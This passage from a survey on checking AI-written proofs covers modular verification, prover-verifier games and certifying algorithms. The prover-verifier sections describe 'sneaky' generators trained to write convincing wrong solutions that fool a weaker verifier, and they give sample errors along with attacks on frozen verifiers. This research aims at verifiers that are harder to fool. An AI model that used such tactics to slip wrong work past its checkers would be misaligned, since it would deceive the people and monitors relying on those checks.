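Two structures connect the modules. A dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. It must contain no loops, since a loop would be a circular argument. A hierarchy records inherited assumptions. If a section begins "let *S* be a vector space", the modules inside it can use *S* without defining it again. Each module inherits from at most one parent, so it cannot inherit conflicting assumptions from two parents.

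The paper illustrates the method with an AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which concerns functions on the rational numbers. An earlier part of the solution shows that a set *S* cannot contain both a nonzero number *d* and its negative −*d*. The proof of a later result, Lemma 5.1, cites this as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* had the same sign. That claim is stronger, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second.

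The original solution misuses an earlier result some distance after stating it, so a reader who remembers only that the result was about signs could miss the difference. The translation puts the result, as it was stated, next to the proof that uses it. The verifier detected the mismatch and rejected Lemma 5.1. This did not require understanding the rest of the solution.

### What the context-length theorem proves

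Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much text each check needs. Suppose that a proof has *n* modules, that the premises, conclusion and proof of each have at most *L* characters, and that assumptions pass down through at most *D* levels. A module then inherits from at most *D* others. It can use at most *L* others, because naming each one takes at least one character. The text needed for one check is therefore at most

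constant × *L* × (*L* + *D* + 1)

This bound does not contain *n*. If a proof becomes ten times as long but its modules stay the same size, the verifier needs ten times as many checks, but each check covers no more text than before. A single call that checks the whole proof has to process ten times as much text.

The theorem assumes that someone has already divided the proof into small modules, which may be the hard part. It also assumes a fixed checking procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. It proves that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) of fixed size can carry out that procedure, but not that the verdicts are correct. The link to accuracy comes from the observation that language models often do worse as their input gets longer. In the Hard2Verify experiment, at least, the translations worked as intended, and the amount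 of text per check did not grow with the length of the proof.

### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments compare Pseudo-Formalization with a baseline in which a language model reads the original proof and lists its errors in a single call. They measure recall (the share of known errors that the verifier finds) and precision (the share of its objections that match a known error).

On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with either Pseudo-Formalization or the baseline, but Pseudo-Formalization mistakenly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. When Barkallah and colleagues scored verdicts on whole solutions instead, Pseudo-Formalization caught many more of the flawed solutions, but its precision was not consistently better. The prompts may explain some of the difference in false flags, since the calibrator is told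 to overlook harmless brevity and routine omitted algebra, while the baseline used the benchmark's original prompt.

A test on research mathematics used 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later announced a correction to a particular theorem, lemma or proposition. The verifier received the uncorrected versions, which contain 109 known errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the baseline and raised fewer other objections at every number of runs, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

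These scores could be too low or too high. An objection that matches no known error may still be correct, because the authors may have overlooked other mistakes or fixed them without saying so. The scoring also checks only the location of an objection, so a verifier gets credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

The smallest benchmark, which has better labels, comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the solutions that AI systems submit. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 distinct errors. A reported error counted as a match only if it identified the same mistake in the same place as the referees did. With one run of GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the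 baseline.

The gap in recall is about three errors out of 24. Barkallah and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to decide which objections matched the referees' findings. When they inspected eight of the matches credited to their method, they disagreed with two. The benchmark has only three correct solutions, so it provides almost no evidence about how often either method rejects a sound proof.

### Is it the format or the separate checking?

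Pseudo-Formalization changes both how a proof is written and how many times a model is called to check it. Barkallah and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes on Hard2Verify by removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Result compared with one call that reads the original |
|---|---|
| Full method | Better |
| No comparison of the translation with the original | Better, but slightly below the full method |
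| Original and translation judged together in one call | Better, but below the full method |
| Modules checked separately, with every objection accepted | Worse |
| Original steps checked in separate calls, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false flags, but many more errors missed |
| Original steps checked in separate calls, with only the problem in view | Worse |

A single model call that saw the translation beside the original proof did better than one that saw only the original, so the format helps even without separate checking. The improvement took extra computation, because a model first had to work through the proof to translate it. Still, a rewrite that states every premise seems to help a model verifier more than the rewrites for clarity that Zhu and colleagues tried.

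Checking parts separately did not help by itself. The version that checked the original steps one by one made about as many calls per solution as the version with modules (9.3 steps against 9.9 modules). Yet it needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as the ordinary baseline found in one run. A step in a written solution is often a paragraph with no statement of what it assumes or what it is meant to establish.

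Even with proofs split into modules, the method did worse than the baseline when the objections were not filtered. False alarms add up across modules and runs. If a verifier wrongly objects to 5% of sound modules and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one module in 40% of sound ten-module proofs. Over eight runs, it would object at least once to 98% of these proofs.

Besides filtering objections, the calibrator on Hard2Verify rereads the original solution, grades each step again and can report errors that the separate checks missed. The full method is therefore partly a whole-proof check with a list of suspected errors to investigate. On First Proof, the calibrator could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original that answered it, and it could not report new errors. The higher recall on First Proof is therefore better evidence that the module checks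 themselves find mistakes.

### What the extra checks cost

The comparison does not equalise computing costs. Eight runs on Hard2Verify cost $30 with the baseline and $264 with Pseudo-Formalization. On the arXiv papers, they cost $76 and $772. One run of Pseudo-Formalization thus costs slightly more than eight runs of the baseline, and comparing the two at the same number of runs gives Pseudo-Formalization about nine or ten times the budget.

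Barkallah and colleagues argue that a larger compute budget would not close the gap between the baseline and checking the proof in parts. Running the baseline more times finds more errors but also adds false ones, so it gains recall but loses precision, and its precision-recall curve remains below the curve for checking in parts. This is a reasonable argument against simply repeating the baseline.

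Money can also be spent on longer reasoning, but the Pseudo-Formalization experiment on Hard2Verify kept both methods at medium reasoning effort. Pandit and colleagues found that going from low to high effort raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean from 61% to 75% when it judged single steps. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare longer reasoning with checking progressively smaller parts of a proof, and the smaller checks gave better results at the same cost. This supports dividing a proof in general, but no one has run the same test on Pseudo-Formalization's translation and comparison stages, which account for about half of its cost on Hard2Verify.

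### When the translation changes the proof

Translating a proof can introduce an error, which can make the verifier reject a proof that was originally correct. It can also repair an error in the original, so that the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

The method guards fairly well against errors introduced when the proof is split into modules, because these errors tend to produce objections and the calibrator compares each objection with the original. Silently repairing a mistake in the original proof is more dangerous, because the repaired module is sound and draws no objection. On Hard2Verify, the calibrator might still notice the mistake when it rereads the original. On First Proof, the calibrator could not report new errors, so the mistake would be missed unless the repair was caught earlier.

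The instructions for the First Proof translations therefore require the model to keep false claims as they are, add no justification, and write "None" where the original asserts something without proof. One check compares each module with the original, and another looks for anything missing from the proof as a whole. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies a similar rule to proofs that pair each Lean step with a sentence of ordinary mathematics. The sentence must not describe a stronger or more detailed argument than the Lean step proves.

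These checks are also calls to a language model, and they can fail. On Hard2Verify, the model had up to three attempts at a translation, and the method used the last one even if it still failed the comparison. Removing the comparison lowered the results only slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. Harmful changes may therefore have been uncommon, or the calibrator may have corrected most of them.

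### When a part loses its context

Checking a step in isolation works badly when the step depends on almost everything before it. One of Ling and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of a list of words, and each step built on all the previous ones. Step-by-step checking scored 51% on this task, no better than judging the whole chain at once.

A missing premise does more harm than an unnecessary one. The verifier can still check a step when it sees an extra statement, but a sound step looks unjustified when a fact it depends on is missing. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions and 90% in MATH solutions. In wrong GSM8K solutions, it objected to about 6% of the correct steps when it had to find the premises itself, but to only 3% when it was given premises identified by a stronger model. The premises it missed may explain some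 of this difference. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B (11% and 10%).

Temporary assumptions are easy to lose when a proof is split into parts. A proof may say "suppose *m* is even", work for half a page and then turn to odd *m*. A line from the first half may be false without that assumption. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore builds a tree in which every point records the current goal and the assumptions in force, and each small check receives both. It uses this tree, rather than the written steps, to decide what to check.

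Some mistakes don't show up in any single step. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives 27 and then 19 more pennies, and the problem is to find how many pennies she has. The generator converts the quarters into 250 pennies and starts from 267. The arithmetic is right and the later steps follow from it, but the generator has misread a question about the number of pennies as one about the value of the coins. Step-by-step checking did not catch this.

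The proof surrounding a claim can mislead the verifier. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system for competition mathematics that treats candidate proofs that look plausible but stop improving as a sign of this problem. The system extracts the claims that a proof depends on, removes the rest of the proof so that the verifier can't follow its flawed argument, and tries independently to prove each claim and its negation. This goes further than checking a proof module by module, because each module still includes the generator's reasoning for its conclusion.

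Checking a proof step by step works only if a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Verify to Amplify*. Their verifier receives the problem and all the steps so far, and decides whether the latest step is valid, given that the earlier ones are. It accepts the chain if every step passes. They point out that even a chain of valid steps need not make progress towards an answer.

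A proof can be correct in every part and still prove the wrong thing, for example by covering only a special case or adding an assumption that the problem did not allow. For the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a check to both methods to compare the proved theorem with the original problem.

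## Can a model be trained to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check?

Training a generator against a small verifier can make its solutions easier for both people and the verifier to check. But in the main experiment, published in 2024, the generator solved about 60% of problems after this training, compared with about 80% after training for correctness alone. A method from 2026 avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution, though its developers did not test whether people find the write-up easier to check.

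Rewording a solution or dividing it into modules works on text that already exists, whereas training changes how the generator writes in the first place. The obvious reward for the generator is the verifier's approval. However, a generator that earns nothing but approval will drift towards whatever the verifier accepts, right or wrong. Prover-verifier games address this by also training the verifier, using wrong solutions written to fool it. ("Prover" is the usual name for the generator in this literature.)

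### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, designed the game for yes-or-no questions. The generator sees the question and sends a message, and the verifier then gives a probability *v* that the answer is "yes". The generator always argues for "yes", even when this is false, while the verifier earns its reward for being right:

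generator's loss = −log *v*

verifier's loss = −log *v* if the true answer is "yes", and −log(1 − *v*) if it is "no"

The generator and verifier therefore cooperate when the answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning some generator can convince it whenever the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning no generator can convince it when the answer is "no".

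Anil and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the generator commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because any informative message would help the verifier recognise the "no" cases. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, its best strategy is a rule that only genuine evidence can satisfy. The generator then does best by supplying that evidence whenever it exists. In this version, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound.

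One of their tests used small images containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of each image and had to say whether the plus was the target colour. After training, the generator's messages pointed the verifier to the plus. When the image had no plus of the target colour, they pointed to the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the generator, or the messages themselves, to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and at most about 1% of false ones. A verifier trained with a generator that was always honest accepted every false claim under the same attack. When the generator is always honest, the verifier can rely on its messages without learning to check them.

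### Helpful and sneaky generators

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to written solutions to grade-school math problems. They used an enlarged version of GSM8K and models from the GPT-4 family. The generator had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute. One generator played two roles, depending on its prompt. Both roles rewarded solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful role required them to be correct and the sneaky role required them to be incorrect.

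Their two conditions are:

- **Completeness:** the helpful generator solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any generator of the same model class can write.

They prove that, as in the original game, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is equivalent to meeting both conditions. The proof assumes that the generator can produce any solution, and it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. A solution also counts as "correct" if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is faulty.

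Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. For a given pair, its scores *V* imply a probability of ranking them properly:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*V* of the correct solution − *V* of the incorrect one))

Equal scores for a correct and an incorrect solution give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for the correct one gives 88%. Training the verifier raises this probability. The generator then trains against the fixed verifier in both roles, and its new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

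### One problem through a round

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

Suppose the generator writes four solutions to this problem, two with the answer 45 and two with the answer 36. The training procedure subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score and converts the result into a reward. The scores in this table are invented, but the rewards follow the paper's rule.

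| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 36, convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 45, unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 36, unconvincing | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful role therefore rewards clear, correct solutions, and the sneaky role rewards convincing wrong ones 36. In the next round, the verifier trains on those wrong solutions, labelled as wrong, so the same tricks get less reward and the sneaky generator has to find new ones.

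OpenAI's samples show how the errors in sneaky solutions can change from round to round. In round 1, the sneaky solution correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but states that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, the multiplication is correct, but the solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 3 × 3 = 9, which makes her father 75. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept this solution. The helpful solution from round 5 is longer than the one the model wrote before the game. For each person, it restates the relevant fact from the problem and then does one calculation.

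The reward rule does not meet the theorem's requirement that every correct solution earn more in the helpful role than any incorrect one. In the table, the unconvincing 45 earns less than the convincing 36. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets the requirement, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

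### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

Because this verifier produces scores rather than accept-or-reject verdicts, Kirchner and colleagues track its progress partly by how long a new sneaky generator has to train before it finds a way to fool the verifier. They ran three kinds of attack on verifiers from each of five rounds, and the attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was one hundredth the size of the generator, measured by compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it was one thousandth the size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

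They also gave the verifier sets of solutions to the same problem and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. That solution was correct more often in later rounds. Half the solutions in every set were correct, so the generator's rising accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

The results depended on the size gap between the generator and the verifier. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the generator, training became unstable, and the generator filled its solutions with empty phrases about introducing "useful notations". When the two were the same size, the generator became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a sneaky generator may easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They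 acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed either problem.

### The test with human checkers

The verifier was meant to stand in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too. They had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training, allowing 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage. The analysis excludes four contractors who did no better than chance.

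Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. The generator began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. With the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful generator's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems.

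This is good evidence that training against a small model can keep solutions legible to people, but weaker evidence that the game makes them easier to check than ordinary human-style working, since the final solutions only matched that level. The 45-second limit may also have exaggerated the harm from training for correctness alone, because those solutions were longer and contractors may not have had time to read them. Every contractor saw a full solution, so the test did not measure how much better people do with a solution than with a bare answer.

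People also became worse at judging the sneaky generator's solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

### The accuracy cost

The helpful generator reached about 60% accuracy, while the generator trained only for correctness reached about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. OpenAI says the helpful generator gained half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness, which would put the original model at about 40%. These scores are low for grade-school problems, partly because the models had little training beyond the initial stage.

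The measured loss of accuracy from training for legibility depends on which correctness-only model is used for comparison. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The generator's two roles also shared one set of weights, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to give wrong answers in the other role.

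Another cause may be that the generator had to use the same text to work out the answer and to give the verifier evidence to check. False starts and private shorthand can help with working out the answer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest letting one model reason without restrictions on form and training another to turn the result into a clear justification.

### Separating the solver from the writer

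Kim and Lee (2026) implement this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a *solver* for correctness alone and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's working for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role, where it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

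This changes the completeness condition so that the generator no longer has to solve every problem, but the verifier must accept the generator's solution whenever the answer is right. Kim and Lee prove that, at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

The experiments used GSM8K-style problems, with Llama-2-7B as both solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. Both models are small and old, and Llama-2-7B has only about five times as many parameters as the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

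| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lowered accuracy by the equivalent of one problem in 1,024. Keeping the answer was easy because the translator's prompt contains it and an instruction to end with it. The result shows that using a separate writer need not lower accuracy much, but not that the solutions became easier to check.

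The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of how much the older game reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training algorithms from Kirchner and colleagues, and they stopped their version after four rounds. They note that its generator could not reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of the low score.

The researchers observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, but they did not test them with people. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The first translation calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then adds 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translation from round 8 calculates 126 and then gives 168 as the answer, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from round 8 contains the same two steps but answers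 126.

The two round 8 texts therefore give the verifier almost the same reasoning, which fits the wrong answer better. To tell them apart, the verifier has to detect the missing step and do the addition itself. One example cannot show how common this is, but the reward does not require the steps to lead to the answer. The translator is rewarded for keeping the answer and getting a high score, and a verifier that can do the last step on its own may score the shortened version highly.

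Training also gives the translator no incentive to make the solver's mistakes easy to see. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to write solutions for those wrong answers too. The translator loses points if it corrects a wrong answer. If it keeps the answer, it still loses points, but with the penalty and four attempts per problem that Kim and Lee used, it always loses fewer for a convincing solution than for an unconvincing one. Catching mistakes therefore depends entirely on the verifier. Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores during training, but not its false acceptance rate.

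### Easier for this verifier or for any verifier?

A generator trained against one verifier may learn to produce what that verifier scores highly instead of learning to write more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this in the early rounds. They trained a very small model to predict whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. By the end of the first round, its predictions were almost perfect, which suggests that surface features revealed the role. A verifier could then score well by detecting the sneaky style. In the last round, the small model did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on such features.

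The human results are the best evidence that the solutions became clearer in general, since the contractors had no part in the training. But a more robust verifier does not guarantee this. In another version of the game, the generator had no roles and earned its reward only from the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. (This comparison comes from the same flawed pilot.)

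Reasoning that one weak language model can easily use seems to be easy for other weak models to use too. Roytburg and colleagues scored reasoning by how well a weak model could finish it, and scores from two different weak models ranked twelve generators similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The score was most closely linked to checking on competition mathematics. Its correlation with the share of one weak verifier's objections that were justified was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared after they controlled for length. They suggest that the weak models did not know enough science to check the facts, however clearly the generator had set out its reasoning.

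Current training may do little to encourage this kind of clarity. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between their score and the scores from three reward models, which developers use to rate a generator's responses during training.

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned a similar measure into a reward. They cut off the generator's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model finish it. The generator earned one reward for its own answer and another if the smaller model reached the right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, accuracy was 77.0% on MATH-500 and 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.2% and 89.4% after training for correctness alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% after training for correctness alone. This method can therefore avoid a legibility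 tax, but it does not always do so.

The choice of reader also affected the result. Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.0% when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model finished its reasoning during training, but 74.0% with a Llama model of the same size. Lee and colleagues used the same Qwen reader to supply the reward and to measure how usable the reasoning was, so their results don't show whether it also became easier for other models to use. The training did not include a sneaky generator.

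Reasoning that carries over well between models can also spread mistakes. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same explanations for medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. The models' agreement with one another rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer such questions correctly. When other models read its explanations, their agreement rose from 11% before the training to 39% after it, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

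In a small survey, 15 researchers tended to rate the kinds of explanation that produced more agreement as clearer. Neither broad agreement among readers nor a high clarity rating is therefore enough to show that an explanation is easier to check. Training also has to penalise convincing wrong solutions, as the sneaky role does.

### Can the sneaky generator still win?

OpenAI says training ends when the sneaky generator can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Such solutions could still exist even if this generator fails to find them. Anil and colleagues likewise note that their own attacks could have missed false proofs that are hard to find. A later generator with more computing power or different training might find what these searches missed.

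Some of the remaining exploits are crude. One sneaky solution from late in round 3 counts the days from 1 November to 28 February as 28 − 11, which it then evaluates as 14. The small verifier scored it highly, though a person would probably reject it at once. Other late solutions contain a single mistake in otherwise sound work. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst piece still received a very low rating. A much stronger model could therefore still find the mistake. It is still unknown what happens when the generator is the strongest model available.

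In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instructed one language model to defend wrong answers while a second one questioned it. The second model rejected most of these defences in both of their tests. However, the first model had not been trained to fool the second, so a model that adapts to its verifier might succeed more often.

The verifier can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Balcan and colleagues warn that a model may change its reasoning after feedback on its mistakes, and the new reasoning may no longer resemble what the verifier learned to check. Repeated rounds of training reduce this problem by adding the generator's latest solutions to the verifier's data. But each round needs problems with known answers, because training requires every solution to be labeled right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing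 learned on such problems will carry over to problems without known answers, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extend the game to several other protocols and test them by having language models check code.

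## When can a checkable certificate replace the verifier's judgement?

A certificate can replace the verifier's judgement if the answer has a short witness, the generator can find it, and an ordinary program checks it. Someone must still confirm that passing the check settles the question the user asked. Under these conditions, the verifier accepts no wrong answers, although it may reject many right ones that the generator cannot prove.

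In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns from examples and can still be fooled by a trick it hasn't seen. With certificates, a person writes the checking procedure in advance and can prove that it never accepts a wrong answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also note that the games mainly serve to train a model, while a fixed procedure can check each answer as the model gives it.

### Certifying algorithms

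The idea comes from ordinary software, which can also give wrong answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes algorithms that return a witness with every output, so that the user can confirm that no bug has affected that output. A separate program, the checker, reads the input, output and witness, and accepts or rejects the output. The user does not have to trust or even understand the algorithm.

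Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Its witness is a pair of multipliers, 1 and −1, and the checker confirms two facts:

- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- The multipliers give 53, since 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The number 53 is a common divisor of 212 and 159 because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. No common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. In general, the checker accepts *g* as the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* if *g* divides both and *g* = *xa* + *yb* for the multipliers *x* and *y* that the program supplied.

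No choice of multipliers can make a wrong answer pass the check. If the program outputs 1, that number divides both inputs, but 212*x* + 159*y* is always a multiple of 53, so no multipliers give 1. If it outputs 106, the multipliers 2 and −2 give 106, but 106 does not divide 159. The false acceptance rate is therefore zero for every possible generator, tested or not.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) separates the two proofs behind such a guarantee. One shows that the checker tests the intended condition, and the other shows that the condition implies a right answer. A bug in the checker breaks the first proof, while the second fails if the condition is too weak. For example, a bug-free checker that tested only whether the answer divides both numbers would accept 1.

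Checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check, so proving them correct is more practical. For example, one of the more complex algorithms in the algorithm library LEDA has a checker that fits on a page. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives computer-assisted proofs that checkers from LEDA are correct.

A bug in LEDA also convinced two of its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, that programs should justify their answers. The library had a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it without any lines crossing. The algorithm was correct, and the developers had tried the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. They took some days to find the bug. At the time, the program supplied a witness only when it answered "planar". They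 later made it support "not planar" answers too, by identifying a part of the graph with one of two patterns that are impossible to draw without a crossing.

### Showing that nothing exists

Claims that something exists tend to be easier to certify than claims that nothing does, because one example proves existence. But claims of nonexistence can also have short witnesses, as the planarity test and linear equations show. If a program returns a solution to a set of linear equations, the user can check it by substitution. If the program reports that *x* + *y* = 3 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 7 have no solution, it can supply the multipliers 2 and −1. Twice the first equation minus the second gives 0 = −1, which is impossible. McConnell and colleagues show that every unsolvable set of linear equations has such multipliers.

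For other problems, a witness exists but may be too long to use. One example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. If it can, the assignment is a short witness. If it cannot, a step-by-step refutation can show this. Each step is easy to check, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

Some claims also cannot have a general scheme of witnesses. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with programs that stop and programs that run forever. If a program stops, a record of its run is a witness that anyone can replay. The claim that a program never stops covers infinitely many steps, and a 1936 theorem of Alan Turing's implies that no scheme of finite, checkable witnesses covers every program that runs forever. There may still be a proof for a particular program,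 for instance that a certain loop can never reach its exit condition. Such a proof must cover all the steps at once, because a list of steps already checked does not show that the program will never stop.

Kang and Kim consider systems in which a language model proposes candidates and a program checks them. The system tries a limited number of candidates and answers "yes" if one passes and "no" otherwise. Every "yes" is correct, but they prove that for problems of this undecidable kind, the system answers "no" to infinitely many that have a solution. A better generator finds more solutions within the same limit, but it cannot make the "no" reliable, because a failed search does not prove that no solution exists.

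Some negative claims become checkable if the verifier can ask questions. Suppose the generator claims that two graphs are not relabelled copies of each other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it started from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough generator can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled graph contains no clue and the generator can only guess. It would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Theorists call this an interactive proof, and it works only if the generator does not learn the verifier's choices in advance.

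### Training a model to prove its own answers

A language model has to learn to produce witnesses, which ordinary software computes by a known method. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to do this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In their protocol, the model first gives its answer. The verifier, a program written for that one kind of question, then exchanges one query and reply with the model in each of a fixed number of rounds before accepting or rejecting.

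As in the prover-verifier games, the verifier must be complete and sound. Soundness here means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability greater than a small number *s*.

The standard for the model is looser, because training will not produce a perfect prover. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β on typical questions, at least a fraction β − *s* of those answers are right. If β is 90% and *s* is 1%, at least 89% are right. The soundness condition is more useful to a user with a single answer, because it holds for that answer and not just on average.

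The experiment used the greatest common divisor. A network with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on this task alone, received two numbers of up to 10,000 and had to write their greatest common divisor and the two multipliers. The verifier asks nothing in this version, and *s* is zero. Amit and colleagues compared three ways of training the model to prove its answers:

1. The model imitates examples that contain the answer and valid multipliers.
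2. After some training of that kind, the model makes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that the verifier accepts.
3. The model imitates annotated examples, which show the first steps of the calculation before the multipliers.

The table gives their results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. Dividing the third column by the second gives the true acceptance rate.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof | True acceptance rate |
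|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none given | – |
| Imitation | 98.8% | 60.3% | 61% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 79% |
| Imitation of annotated examples | 98.6% | 96.0% | 97% |

The false acceptance rate is zero in every row, but the verifier is more useful in some rows than in others. With plain imitation, it rejected 12 wrong answers and 385 right ones per 1,000, so a user who threw away every rejected answer would lose about 32 right answers for each error avoided. With annotated examples, it rejected 14 wrong answers and 26 right ones. A rejection can mean that the witness was faulty but the answer was right, as McConnell and colleagues note about certifying algorithms.

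Finding the proof can be much harder than finding the answer. A model might correctly answer that the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1 by noticing that they seem to share no factor greater than 1. The proof uses the multipliers −11 and 13 (−11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1), which are hard to guess. Euclid's algorithm finds them through repeated division, and the annotations give the model the first few steps.

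A simple program removes the annotations and passes only the multipliers to the verifier. The reasoning helps the generator find the certificate, but the verifier doesn't need it. This is one way to avoid the conflict that Kirchner and colleagues met in prover-verifier games, where the prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to convince the verifier. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than their annotations had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

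Once the model could prove some answers, reinforcement learning needed no example proofs, but it was slow. Its single run took one month and four days on one GPU, while each run that varied annotation length took about 75 minutes.

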